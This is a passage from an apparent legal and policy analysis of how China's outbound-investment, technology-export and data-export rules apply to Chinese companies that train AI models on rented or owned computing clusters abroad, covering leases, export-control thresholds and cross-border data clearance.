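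Article 15 establishes a national security review, which NDRC and MOFCOM conduct with other departments. They can review an investment that affects or may affect national security, and also a later transfer or disposal of related assets and interests. The Hangzhou company could therefore complete its filing in 2026, sell the data centre to a foreign buyer in 2028 and face a review of the sale. The organisations and people involved must cooperate and obey the decision. The duty to cooperate would give reviewers a strong basis for asking how many chips a cluster had and what they were for. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) points out that the regulation did not settle the review's scope, procedure or thresholds when it came out.

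Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (ODI is outbound direct investment) interprets this power as covering deals made wholly outside China, wherever the companies are incorporated. That goes further than the opening words of Article 2, which apply the regulation to investments by investors within China. The two can be reconciled if a person or company in China backs the foreign companies. Otherwise, the firm's reading has much less support in the text.

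Investors face penalties for making a prohibited investment, skipping a required approval or filing, submitting false materials or refusing to cooperate with a security review. Officials can confiscate illegal gains, order the investor to stop or to dispose of its shares or assets by a deadline, and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. They can also fine the executives responsible up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to Xie, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation* adds that some violations may be crimes.

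Lawyers disagree about the size of the company's fine. Pillsbury, a US law firm, puts it at 0.1% to 1% of the investment, while Xie and colleagues say up to 10%. A misread per-mille sign would explain the difference, since 10‰ is 1%. On a $400 million data centre, Pillsbury's range gives a fine of $400,000 to $4 million, which is very little for a large technology company. An order to sell the data centre would be far more serious, as would a three-year ban if the company was still expanding.

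### The measures in force since December

NDRC issued new measures on 22 October 2026 to align its rules with Order 837. They took effect on 1 December, as 每日经济新闻's *新版《对外投资管理办法》今天起施行* (2026) confirmed, and Order 11 lapsed.

Order 11 dealt mainly with companies and other organisations, and covered individuals only when they invested through foreign companies they controlled. The new measures repeat Order 837's wider definition of an investor, so a founder living in Shanghai who personally buys shares in a Singapore company now counts as one. It is less clear how much such a person must file, because Order 837 leaves the details to separate rules from NDRC and MOFCOM. Song, Yu and colleagues, also at Han Kun, expect officials to follow an individual's investment from the first transfer of funds to its sale or reinvestment, and to look at substance as well as legal form.

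NDRC also strengthened its rules on reinvestment, meaning further investment abroad by a foreign subsidiary. In 新华网's *在制度上更好保障对外投资发展和安全* (2026), an NDRC official told the state news agency that the new measures improved reinvestment reporting, but gave no new dollar threshold. Xinhua's English account, *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026), refers to "large overseas reinvestment projects", which suggests that small ones are still not covered. Officials will also expect a report on preliminary work for a few very large projects that bear on China's diplomatic relations. This partly reverses NDRC's 2017 reform, which dropped an early report for deals above $300 million.

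Investors must report danger to staff and property as adverse events. They must now also report foreign demands to hand over technology or dispose of stakes, according to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026), and the NDRC official mentioned demands for data as well. If the Malaysian government ordered a Chinese-owned data centre to hand over its customers' records, the owner would probably have to tell NDRC, and Beijing might learn something about the customers as a result.

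A new annual report may be the change that most improves NDRC's view of overseas projects. Until now, NDRC heard about a typical project when the investor filed and again when the project was finished, and might hear nothing more even if the owner later replaced the machines several times. Chu describes the annual reports as covering sensitive investments, though the NDRC official mentioned no such limit. If Chu is right, an ordinary data centre in Johor would be exempt.

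杭州网's *护航对外投资高质量发展，新办法12月1日起施行* (2026), a reprint of a People's Daily article, quotes lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun who say the result is continuing duties before, during and after an investment. They also note that Articles 48 and 67 of the new measures subject professional advisers to duties and penalties under NDRC's rules for the first time. Law firms and accountants set up many of the companies through which Chinese groups invest abroad, and they may refuse to help a client hide such a company if they risk punishment themselves.

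### Whether renting chips is an investment

These approval and filing requirements apply to investments, but most of the publicly known large training deals, such as ByteDance's with Aolani, are leases. A lease may have to be filed or reported if it counts as an investment, but there is no reason to notify the investment agencies if it is only the purchase of a service.

The text gives a regulator room to interpret it broadly. Article 2 covers assets as well as enterprises, and an Nvidia server is an asset. It also covers "other related interests" acquired by "other means". Order 11's definition was just as open-ended. Its Chinese text, 国家发展改革委's *企业境外投资管理办法* (2017), lists eight activities that count as investment, including acquiring the right to use land abroad and controlling foreign assets by agreement, and says that the list is not complete.

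A long lease can also give the tenant most of what an owner would have. A company that reserves a whole cluster for five years decides what runs on it and can exclude other users. Chips lose value quickly, so they may be worth a fraction of their original price when the operator gets them back. A regulator concerned with substance over legal form could say that the tenant had bought the machines' useful life. Zhong Lun's *从「出海经营」到「全球治理」* (2026) describes the new regime as one that looks through legal structures and is beginning to reach beyond flows of capital.

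The opposing argument is that rent is unlike the means that Article 2 names. Contributing capital, taking shares, lending money and giving a guarantee all put the investor's wealth at risk in someone else's business. Rent pays for a period of use, and the tenant has nothing left to sell when it ends. A lawyer would normally read "other means" as covering things similar to those on the list.

The interests that Article 2 names don't fit ByteDance's rental of Aolani's servers well either. The Chinese phrase behind "management rights" means the right to run something as a business, and Xie and colleagues translate it as "operation and management rights". ByteDance can choose the programs that run on the servers, but Aolani operates them. Order 11 defined control as holding more than half of a company's votes, or otherwise being able to direct its business, finances, staff or technology, and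 renting a company's servers gives a tenant neither. The right to use land is weaker evidence that Article 2 covers rentals than it may seem. Private parties in China cannot own land, so a land-use right there is a kind of property that its holder can often sell or mortgage, and NDRC may have had similar rights abroad in mind.

Order 837 also treats services as a separate subject, since Article 14 leaves cross-border trade in services, data flows and foreign exchange to their own laws. If renting a server were an investment, renting an office in Singapore or opening an account with Amazon's cloud presumably would be too, because Article 2 sets no minimum size or duration that would separate these from renting a 36,000-chip cluster.

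Lawyers who advise Chinese companies don't seem to treat leases as investments. *Greater China*, the law firm HFW's introduction for companies going abroad, lists new foreign entities, mergers, share purchases and capital increases as its examples of investments. Xie and colleagues discuss overseas computing power, but they ask whether using it would export data or technical services from China. Neither source rules out that a lease could require a filing.

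An ordinary cloud contract is therefore probably a service, however large it is. Some contracts have terms that bring them closer to an investment. A customer might pay so far in advance that it is in effect financing the purchase of the chips, or it might have an option to buy them at the end. A mainland parent might guarantee a subsidiary's rent, which an operator has good reason to want if it has agreed to a seven-year contract with a newly formed subsidiary. Guarantees are among the means that Article 2 lists. SAFE separately registers mainland companies' guarantees of foreign debts, so a guarantee may leave a record in China even when the lease does not.

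NDRC could remove much of the doubt by stating that exclusive leases above a certain value count as control of assets by agreement. The wording of Article 2 is loose enough to allow that reading. The official who explained the new measures promised updated answers to common questions, which could include this clarification.

A lease treated as a service still creates records if the mainland parent pays the rent itself. The parent's bank should check that a real contract supports the payment, and Chinese companies generally have to notify the tax office when they pay more than $50,000 abroad for services. An official with access to those records could search for large payments to data-centre operators. The contract might describe the purchase only as cloud services, but it would give a name, a price and a term, which is more than the investment forms would give.

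### Money earned abroad

A foreign subsidiary leaves none of those traces when it pays from its own revenue. ByteDance earns large sums outside China from TikTok, and its foreign subsidiaries could spend that revenue on chips or rent without sending money from China, so no Chinese bank would have an outgoing payment to register.

Whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary should still report its spending to NDRC depends on what it buys. If the subsidiary builds its own data centre, that is a reinvestment. Order 11 already covered reinvestment by foreign companies under mainland control, and Article 33 of Order 837 confirms that reinvestment belongs within the regime. Under Order 11, a subsidiary using its own money had to report non-sensitive projects of $300 million or more to NDRC. Rent, however, is an operating expense. If renting chips counts as buying a service, a subsidiary could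 spend a billion dollars of foreign revenue on it without having to submit anything to NDRC or MOFCOM.

Looking through layers of companies works best when a mainland company is at the top, because officials can follow its ownership down to a data centre in Johor. But three of the largest Chinese groups, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each have a Cayman Islands company at the top, with their mainland businesses on some branches and many of their foreign subsidiaries on others. Officials who started from Alibaba's Hangzhou operating companies and followed their shareholdings down might never reach Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

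That makes it hard to say who the "investor within China" is when such a subsidiary spends its own money. Regulators could treat the individuals who control the group as the investors if they live in China, since Order 837 covers resident individuals. This would work for a start-up with a dominant founder but less well for a listed group with thousands of shareholders. Regulators could also adopt Morrison Foerster's broad reading of the security review, under which the place of incorporation does not matter. Neither approach produces a routine filing, so officials would already have to know about the deal to act on it.

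### How the rules apply to the five arrangements

An owned cluster with a mainland investor behind it easily fits the definition of outbound investment. Order 11 expressly counted building or expanding fixed assets abroad, so a later purchase of servers arguably falls within it too. Chinese officials would know the owner, the site and the budget, and could order the investor to sell, but they would know less about the customers. A Chinese operator may fill its building with machines that belong to an American cloud company, so very little of the computing there would be Chinese even though the filing shows a large Chinese investment.

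When a subsidiary leases a cluster, the agencies would usually have a record of the subsidiary but not of the lease. A mainland group can set up a Singapore company with a million dollars of capital, report that investment correctly, and have the company sign a lease for several hundred million dollars. The filing would contain almost no information about the subsidiary's real business.

Setting up a foreign company counts as an investment however little it costs, so the developer in the hard-drive case should have filed for its Singapore and Kuala Lumpur companies if a mainland company was the investor behind them. Huang and Lin do not say whether it did. The offshore holding company and the three Malaysian directors would not have excused it, because both agencies' rules cover investments made through intermediate companies, down to the company that does the business. But that structure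 would have made a failure to file hard to detect. The sums invested in such companies can be tiny, and a filing would not have shown the 300 rented servers.

A Chinese customer that uses an independent intermediary owns no part of the company that holds the chips. If it only pays for computing time, the argument that it has made an investment is even weaker than for a direct lease. Speedmatrix's dealings with Alibaba involved more than paying for computing time. If Apex did pay the deposits listed in Megaspeed's records, it was arguably helping to finance the purchase of chips. Its pledge also gave it an interest in some of Speedmatrix's equipment. This arrangement would come close to the wording of Article 2, but Alibaba's Cayman structure might still have kept the deal out of the filing system.

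Once a company has moved its parent, founders and assets abroad, there is no obvious investor left with duties under Order 837. The order matters more during the move, because Article 15 lets officials review the transfer of assets and interests connected with an outbound investment. Geopolitechs reports speculation that the Manus case helped prompt the regulation, though neither the text nor the official explanation mentions the company. A founder who moves to Singapore but spends much of the year in Beijing may still be covered. Mayer Brown warns that regular presence in China could be enough to make someone an investor under the regulation, even if they are not a Chinese citizen.

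### Capital as a measure of computing

China's outbound-investment regime has become much better at tracking ownership since 2017. It covers subsidiaries of subsidiaries and individual founders, and officials can reopen a deal after it has closed. But it records how much money is invested, which is a poor measure of how much training a cluster can do.

The $300 million threshold for reinvestment under Order 11 shows how much could go unreported. At the price in Megaspeed's records, a foreign subsidiary that spent just under $300 million of its own revenue could buy 92 racks of GB300s, or 6,624 chips, and put them in a rented building. US rules would stop most Chinese groups from buying those chips, so this is only a way to gauge the threshold. On the same assumptions as for the other clusters, it could perform

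6,624 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a month.

It would pass the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk in under three weeks, but the subsidiary would not have had to report the purchase to NDRC. A lower reporting threshold would cover the purchase, along with many warehouses and battery factories. An official could not tell them apart by price, since $300 million could also pay for a building with no chips in it.

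An entry for computing capacity would do more. NDRC said in October that it would issue new forms to go with the measures, and these could ask data-centre investors for the number and type of chips, the main customers and whether the site would train models. Data-centre owners could answer most of these questions from their own records. To collect this information from companies that rent computing capacity, NDRC would first have to decide that a lease was an investment.

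## Technology export controls on models, know-how and computing clusters

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor may have no investment to report, but it still has to get its training code to the machines, and it usually relies on engineers who learned their skills in China. Chinese law controls technology exports separately from outbound investment, regardless of who owns the computers abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed extending these controls to the most powerful AI models and to the techniques for running very large clusters. The proposal sets thresholds in operations, parameters and chips, which describe a training run much more closely than the investment forms do.

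### What counts as a technology export

China's technology trade regulations define a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to abroad through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation. MOFCOM restated this definition in July 2025, in answers translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). The regulations cover patent licences, trade secrets and technical services, so a company can export technology by emailing a file or sending someone to give advice.

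The export catalogue, which MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain, determines which of three classes a technology belongs to:

- Prohibited technologies may not leave China.
- Restricted technologies may leave only with a licence from MOFCOM.
- Technologies not in the catalogue may leave freely, but the exporter has to register the contract.

A company needs permission to export a restricted technology before it starts serious negotiations. The two ministries have 30 working days to review the application. If they approve it, the company can negotiate and sign a contract, then submit the contract to apply for the licence. The licence decision can take another 15 working days.

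This procedure is designed for a contract between a Chinese seller and a foreign buyer. When a company uploads its own code to rented servers, its contract with the operator covers computing time, not the sale of the code.

China's export control catalogue has already given Beijing a say over the sale of a business abroad. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to the catalogue's restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale.

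A separate regime under the Export Control Law covers goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, says the two regimes only partly overlap. It also says regulators increasingly look beyond changes of ownership to whether AI technology has in substance left China.

### From the summer talks to the October draft

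MOFCOM had discussed tighter controls with the companies before it published anything. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on limiting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The proposals covered models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says Reuters reported that officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

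The two ministries published a draft on 16 October in the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement 48 (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

The draft is narrower than the July reports suggested. People abroad could still use even the most advanced Chinese models over the internet. Training data matters mainly because a model trained on certain kinds of data would be subject to control. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies, which is believable given how well the exemptions suit their businesses.

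The comment period closed on 15 November 2026. The catalogue's previous revision took more than six months to go from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final version on 15 July. At the same pace, this one would become final in late April 2027.

### The entries on models, agents and clusters

The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) covers the annex in the most detail. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gives the same tests for models.

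| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size; also core technology of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass any one of three tests of planning, teamwork and tool use; also fast decision-making systems that meet several conditions together |
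| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards, including fast connections, recovery from faults, scheduling of communication and combining different types of chip |

Core data is China's most sensitive legal category of data, above important data. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training.

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks. It would pass the planning test if it could break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. The teamwork test requires at least 60 agents working at once, 85% agreement between them, and a completion time no more than twice that of a single agent. For tool use, an agent must work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time, and succeed 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

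Several existing models are large enough to be covered. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan (2026, *China implements restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*), and so does Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, according to 荣. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 puts it in the top ten. Its published weights fall outside the controls for a reason explained below.

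The parameter test could apply to much smaller training runs than the test of operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters on any one token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It would take

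6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, the 300 rented servers in the hard-drive case could perform the smaller number of operations in under four months. The draft could therefore restrict a model trained on a fairly modest cluster.

Counting cards has the opposite weakness of ignoring their speed. A cluster of 9,000 B200s would be below the cluster threshold but could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. If a Chinese chip were a third as fast, a company could need 27,000 to do the same work in the same time, and would be far above the threshold.

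### Deploying a model abroad and selling access to it

MOFCOM said in a question-and-answer statement on the day of the announcement that the main test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers counts as an export, but offering it through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model) does not.

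API access and local installation differ in who could obtain the model's weights. An API customer sends text and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. If the developer installs the model in a foreign bank's data centre, the bank's staff might be able to copy them. MOFCOM makes an exception for lightweight versions that run on users' own devices. These versions also give customers the weights, but a model small enough for a phone is presumably much weaker.

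The controls do not cover technology that has already been published, whether through open-source release or in an academic paper. However, MOFCOM lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences, which suggests that a developer would need a licence to release a restricted model, but that anyone could send it abroad afterwards. The exclusion for published technology would not cover closed models such as ERNIE 5.0.

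Automatic licences would also be available when Chinese companies export technology to overseas computing centres that they build and run themselves. In the same answers, MOFCOM says such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. It offers similar treatment for models installed in a company's own cloud abroad, if the risks are relatively controllable, and for joint research using foreign resources.

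The catalogue's purpose explains this leniency. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, said that updating it helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). When Alibaba sends code to its own data centre in Johor, no foreign company acquires it, so a government worried about losing technology has little reason to object, even if the training run is enormous. The size of the run would matter much more than who owned the data centre if the government were trying to enforce a cap on training.

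A leased cluster doesn't obviously qualify for automatic licensing. ByteDance, for example, would neither build nor run the cluster it planned to rent from Aolani. A company might argue that a cluster reserved for its exclusive use is its "own cloud", but MOFCOM has not defined the term in its answers.

If leases needed ordinary licences, the two stages of review could take up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. Aolani's 36,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so ByteDance too would have good reason to ask for automatic licences.

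### The registration duty

The ministries did not wait for the final catalogue before collecting information. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register on MOFCOM's online system before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but were not yet complete. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad;
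- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or ultimate controller of technology in China changes to a foreign one;
- MOFCOM specifically requires registration in other circumstances.

Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. On the form, the exporter identifies itself and the recipient, and gives the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value of the export. The announcement's summary of the form has no entry for the number of chips or the address of a data centre, although a truthful answer about use could reveal that the technology was for training a model.

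These circumstances are narrower than MOFCOM's test for the final catalogue. A Hangzhou parent that lets its Singapore subsidiary use its training code is arguably licensing technology for use abroad. But if the parent rents the servers itself and has its own engineers run the code, it still owns the code and no other company is using it, so it could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to register. MOFCOM reserved the power to add circumstances, so it could settle the matter with a notice.

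Registration may work more like approval than the announcement suggests. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to Stan. If the report is accurate, MOFCOM gave the companies some form of permission, because companies that only had to notify the ministry would not have needed to obtain rights from it.

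### One training run, step by step

Suppose a Hangzhou company designs a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters. Its Singapore subsidiary rents 12,000 B200 GPUs in Johor from a non-Chinese operator. Engineers in Hangzhou write the code and run most of the training remotely, while a few colleagues fly out to help. None of the training data belongs to a restricted category.

The code leaves China first. Sending it abroad probably counts as an export, even though the company controls it throughout. MOFCOM's answers treat installing a restricted model in a company's own foreign cloud as an export, although the company still controls the model, and it would be odd to apply a different test to code. The company's lawyers might argue that its continued control of the code means nobody has transferred anything.

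The company would also need to know whether the code is a restricted technology. The design fixes the number of parameters before training begins, so officials could treat the code as core technology of a large model when it leaves China. The other two tests for models, which look at the number of operations used in training and the model's ranking, are harder to apply before training, so officials would have to rely on the company's plans.

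The cluster entry may apply more clearly than the model entry. Some of the 12,000 chips working on one job will fail during the run, so the software has to save progress, work around the failures and keep data moving between the remaining chips. The draft list includes both fault recovery and communication scheduling. It would exempt standard open-source tools for these tasks, but not a company's unpublished improvements to them. The company might therefore need a licence for its cluster software even to train a model of only 500 billion parameters.

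Know-how can also leave China through engineers' work, without any file being sent. Article 13 of Order 837, the outbound-investment regulation, treats sending technical staff abroad and guiding work remotely as possible transfers of technology. A transfer would still require someone abroad to receive the technology. An engineer who teaches the Singapore subsidiary's local staff to keep 12,000 chips working together gives them know-how from China, but one who only loads the data and monitors the run may teach them nothing. The four engineers in the hard-drive case could have completed their trip without explaining their methods to the data centre's staff.

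Whether remote work transfers know-how abroad also depends on how it is done. If an engineer in Hangzhou gives instructions to colleagues in Singapore, the colleagues may learn to do the job themselves. If the engineer types the commands directly into the rented servers, no one abroad receives the know-how, although any new code still crosses the border.

Article 13 belongs to a regulation on investment, so a company that only rents chips could argue that the article doesn't apply. The technology regulations would still cover technical services that the company provided to people abroad. But officials would struggle to enforce either set of rules without knowing what the company's engineers were doing. Immigration records might show that five employees flew to Kuala Lumpur, but not whether they were training a model or attending a trade fair.

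During training, the rented chips turn the code and data into weights. No technology leaves China at this stage except any updates the engineers send. When the company copies the finished weights to Hangzhou, technology enters China, so this is not an export either.

The company could later export the weights by sending them from Hangzhou to a customer's servers in Frankfurt. It would not need an export licence to sell German customers access through an API. It could also leave a copy of the weights in Johor and serve customers from there, and that copy would never have crossed China's border.

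A company might also split training between countries. For example, it could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations in China, send the partly trained model to Johor and perform another 5 × 10²⁵ there. The finished model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, but the exported version would not. If the exported version also had fewer than 2 trillion parameters, was not in the top ten and used no restricted data, the company would not need a licence under the model entry to send it abroad.

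### Weights that have never been in China

On the ordinary meaning of the definition, an export has to start inside China, so weights created in Johor that have stayed outside China cannot be a technology export from China. If the Singapore subsidiary sold the weights to a buyer in Dubai, the whole transaction would take place abroad.

MOFCOM could still have a claim if the Hangzhou parent owned the rights to the model. The registration duty covers transfers of ownership as well as licences, and the parent can sell its rights to a file stored in Johor. Officials could argue that the technology belongs to a Chinese company and that selling it to a foreigner moves it out of China, wherever the file is. This reading is plausible for a sale, but it would not cover a company that kept the model and used it abroad. A group could also weaken the claim by having its foreign subsidiary own the model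 from the start.

Another argument for treating the weights as controlled is that they were produced with Chinese code. If the code was exported without a licence, MOFCOM could punish the company for that, but the weights themselves would not become a controlled export. The company would also have a good reply, because MOFCOM says the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. Officials could answer that the draft lists large models themselves, so a model is a technology and not merely a product.

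The US AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration shelved, shows how a government could control model weights created abroad if it does so explicitly and can identify a connection to its own country. The rule controlled the weights of some closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered certain weights produced outside the United States because they were made with controlled American chips.

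When a Chinese company trains AI abroad on Nvidia chips, China could not claim jurisdiction through the chips, but it could do so through the code or the company. China's Ministry of Commerce took a similar approach to minerals in October 2025, when it announced that certain rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese technology would need its permission. It suspended the rule the following month during a trade truce with the United States. A similar rule for AI could cover model weights trained abroad with restricted Chinese code.

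The Export Control Law gives China a more direct way to control models trained abroad. It defines exports to include Chinese citizens and companies providing controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals, as well as items leaving China. If Beijing placed the weights of advanced models on the dual-use list, a Hangzhou company might need a licence to give them to a buyer in Dubai, even if they had been trained and stored only in Johor. The October draft doesn't do this because it would amend the technology catalogue, not the dual-use list.

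Even these broader rules would mainly control who received a finished model. A company that trained a model in Johor and kept it for use in its own products would not have provided it to anyone. Beijing could control that training run through export law only by acting when the code or know-how left China.

### Which clusters would appear in the records

If the draft became final, MOFCOM would receive applications describing exported technologies and could also learn about some clusters from them. These records would cover Chinese-owned data centres best. Alibaba, for example, would have to apply before sending restricted technology to its own site in Johor, even if the licence was automatic. An official could compile a partial list of such sites from the applications. The list would omit sites that used only published or unrestricted technology, and it would not include each site's chip count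 unless MOFCOM asked for it.

A leased cluster would appear in the registration records only if the tenant decided that its code was restricted and that uploading it was an export. The tenant might then list its Singapore subsidiary as the recipient and not mention the cluster's operator in Malaysia. Frequent code updates could also make the records difficult to use. Current registration rules let a company combine several technologies on one form if it exports them to the same recipient at the same time, but otherwise it should normally file separately. A team that changes its training code every day would therefore have a reason to treat most changes as too minor to report.

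If the draft had applied at the time of the hard-drive case and the training program was restricted, the developer might have had to register it. The developer's 300 servers would have been far below the 10,000-card threshold, so the cluster entry would not have helped officials find them. An intermediary would create another gap, because if Speedmatrix held the chips and Alibaba's engineers ran code on them remotely, Alibaba could say it was buying a service and conclude that it had exported nothing to Speedmatrix.

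According to 荣, a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete design for a 10,000-card computing centre to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to sell the source code of its cluster-management system. MOFCOM could therefore know a great deal about a centre that a Chinese supplier designed for a Saudi customer, even if no Chinese company trained models there. But if an American supplier had designed a larger centre in Johor, MOFCOM might know nothing about it, even if ByteDance rented every chip.

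A company leaving China would create its most important record when it moved. If its technology was on the draft list and control passed to a foreign parent, it would have to register the change. 荣 credits the Manus case with helping to bring about the new controls. But once the company's code and researchers were in Singapore, it could train new models without exporting anything from China. It would have reason to contact MOFCOM again only if people still in China sent it restricted technology.

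## Data export rules and the training data that leaves China

A company in Hangzhou that sends enough personal records to Johor needs clearance under Chinese data law, regardless of who owns the servers there. Training data normally has to reach the servers before training starts, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could in principle learn of an offshore training run in advance. That depends mostly on what the data contains.

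The rules are based on three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to keep the personal and important data they gather in China inside the country (Networks Asia, *New China Cybersecurity Law comes with data protection fangs*). The Data Security Law of 2021 regulates important data no matter who holds it. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers any information about an identifiable person unless the holder has made it truly anonymous. It sets stricter duties for sensitive information, which includes face scans, health records, bank accounts, people's movements and anything about children under 14.

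### What counts as an export

Under the CAC's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), its measures on security assessments, a company exports data when it provides abroad data that it collected or generated in its operations in mainland China. The definition doesn't depend on how the data travels, so carrying a hard drive abroad counts just as uploading the data does. According to the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024), the CAC's guide for applicants describes data export as including both cases where the company sends the data out and cases where someone abroad looks up or downloads data stored on a server in China.

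If servers in Johor read training data from storage in Hangzhou, that counts as an export, even if they read a little at a time and never keep a full copy. An engineer in Hangzhou who reads data on the Johor servers or copies the model weights home exports nothing, because the data is coming into China. Hong Kong counts as abroad under these rules, so a company that keeps its H200s there needs the same clearance for its data as it would in Malaysia.

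The argument that uploading to rented servers transfers nothing to anyone is weaker for data than for code. According to Securiti's *China's New Measures for Security Assessment of Data Exports*, the CAC's guide covers data that a company moves abroad for storage. A transfer to the group's own foreign subsidiary is an ordinary example of an export.

### The three routes and the 2024 exemptions

The current thresholds come from provisions that the CAC issued on 22 March 2024, which Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, gives in English. For most companies they work like this:

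| What the company sends abroad, counting from 1 January | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Personal information about 1 million people or more, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 | Sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient, or obtain a certificate |
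| Non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |
| Data that is neither personal nor important | None of these |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment for personal information in any quantity, unless an exemption applies.

The thresholds depend on how many people the data covers, regardless of its size. Exporting a spreadsheet of a million names and telephone numbers requires an assessment, even though the file is smaller than 100 megabytes. A petabyte of computer-generated images may add nothing to the count because it may not include anyone's data.

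Only the security assessment reliably gives the CAC advance notice. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office and must wait for the result, which is valid for three years. With a standard contract, the data can leave as soon as the contract takes effect, and the company has ten working days from that date to file the contract. Certification involves an accredited body instead of the CAC. It became fully usable only on 1 January 2026, when detailed measures took effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

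The 2024 provisions also exempt several kinds of transfer regardless of size. A company may send personal information abroad without any of the three procedures if the transfer is necessary to carry out a contract with the person (such as a hotel booking), to manage its staff, or to protect someone's life or property in an emergency. Personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again is also exempt, provided the company added no personal information or important data from China. None of these exemptions was designed for AI training. A chatbot company may need to send a user's question abroad to answer it, but it would struggle to show that carrying out its contract with the user required training its next model on the question.

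Later changes have been smaller. Since January 2025 companies have also been able to send personal information abroad to fulfil a legal duty. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), the CAC clarified in early 2026 that a company using contracts or certificates must apply for an assessment once its total for the year passes the higher threshold, and that the assessment also covers data it has already sent. On 24 July the CAC published answers that dealt with staff records, according to Mok's *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations* (2026). A draft from the summer would make companies with very large holdings of personal information register and set up an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026). Registration could give officials a better list of who holds such data,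 but it wouldn't show where those companies train their models.

### Important data

Important data is harder to recognise than personal data. Regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data about particular fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. A company could find it hard to tell whether a crawl of Chinese engineering forums fits that definition.

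Under the 2024 provisions, companies have to identify their important data, but they needn't apply for an assessment on that ground unless a government department or region has told them that the data is important or has said so publicly. In practice, they check national, sector and regional catalogues, as Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* advises. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls the designations "spotty" and warns that companies may export important data without realising it.

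Car makers have some of the most detailed guidance. Eight government departments issued guidelines on exporting car data in January 2026. They did so because the earlier definitions were so broad that companies could not tell what they covered, according to *行稳致远* (段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues, 2026). There are no comparable national guidelines for general-purpose AI, but the city of Beijing has published its own list.

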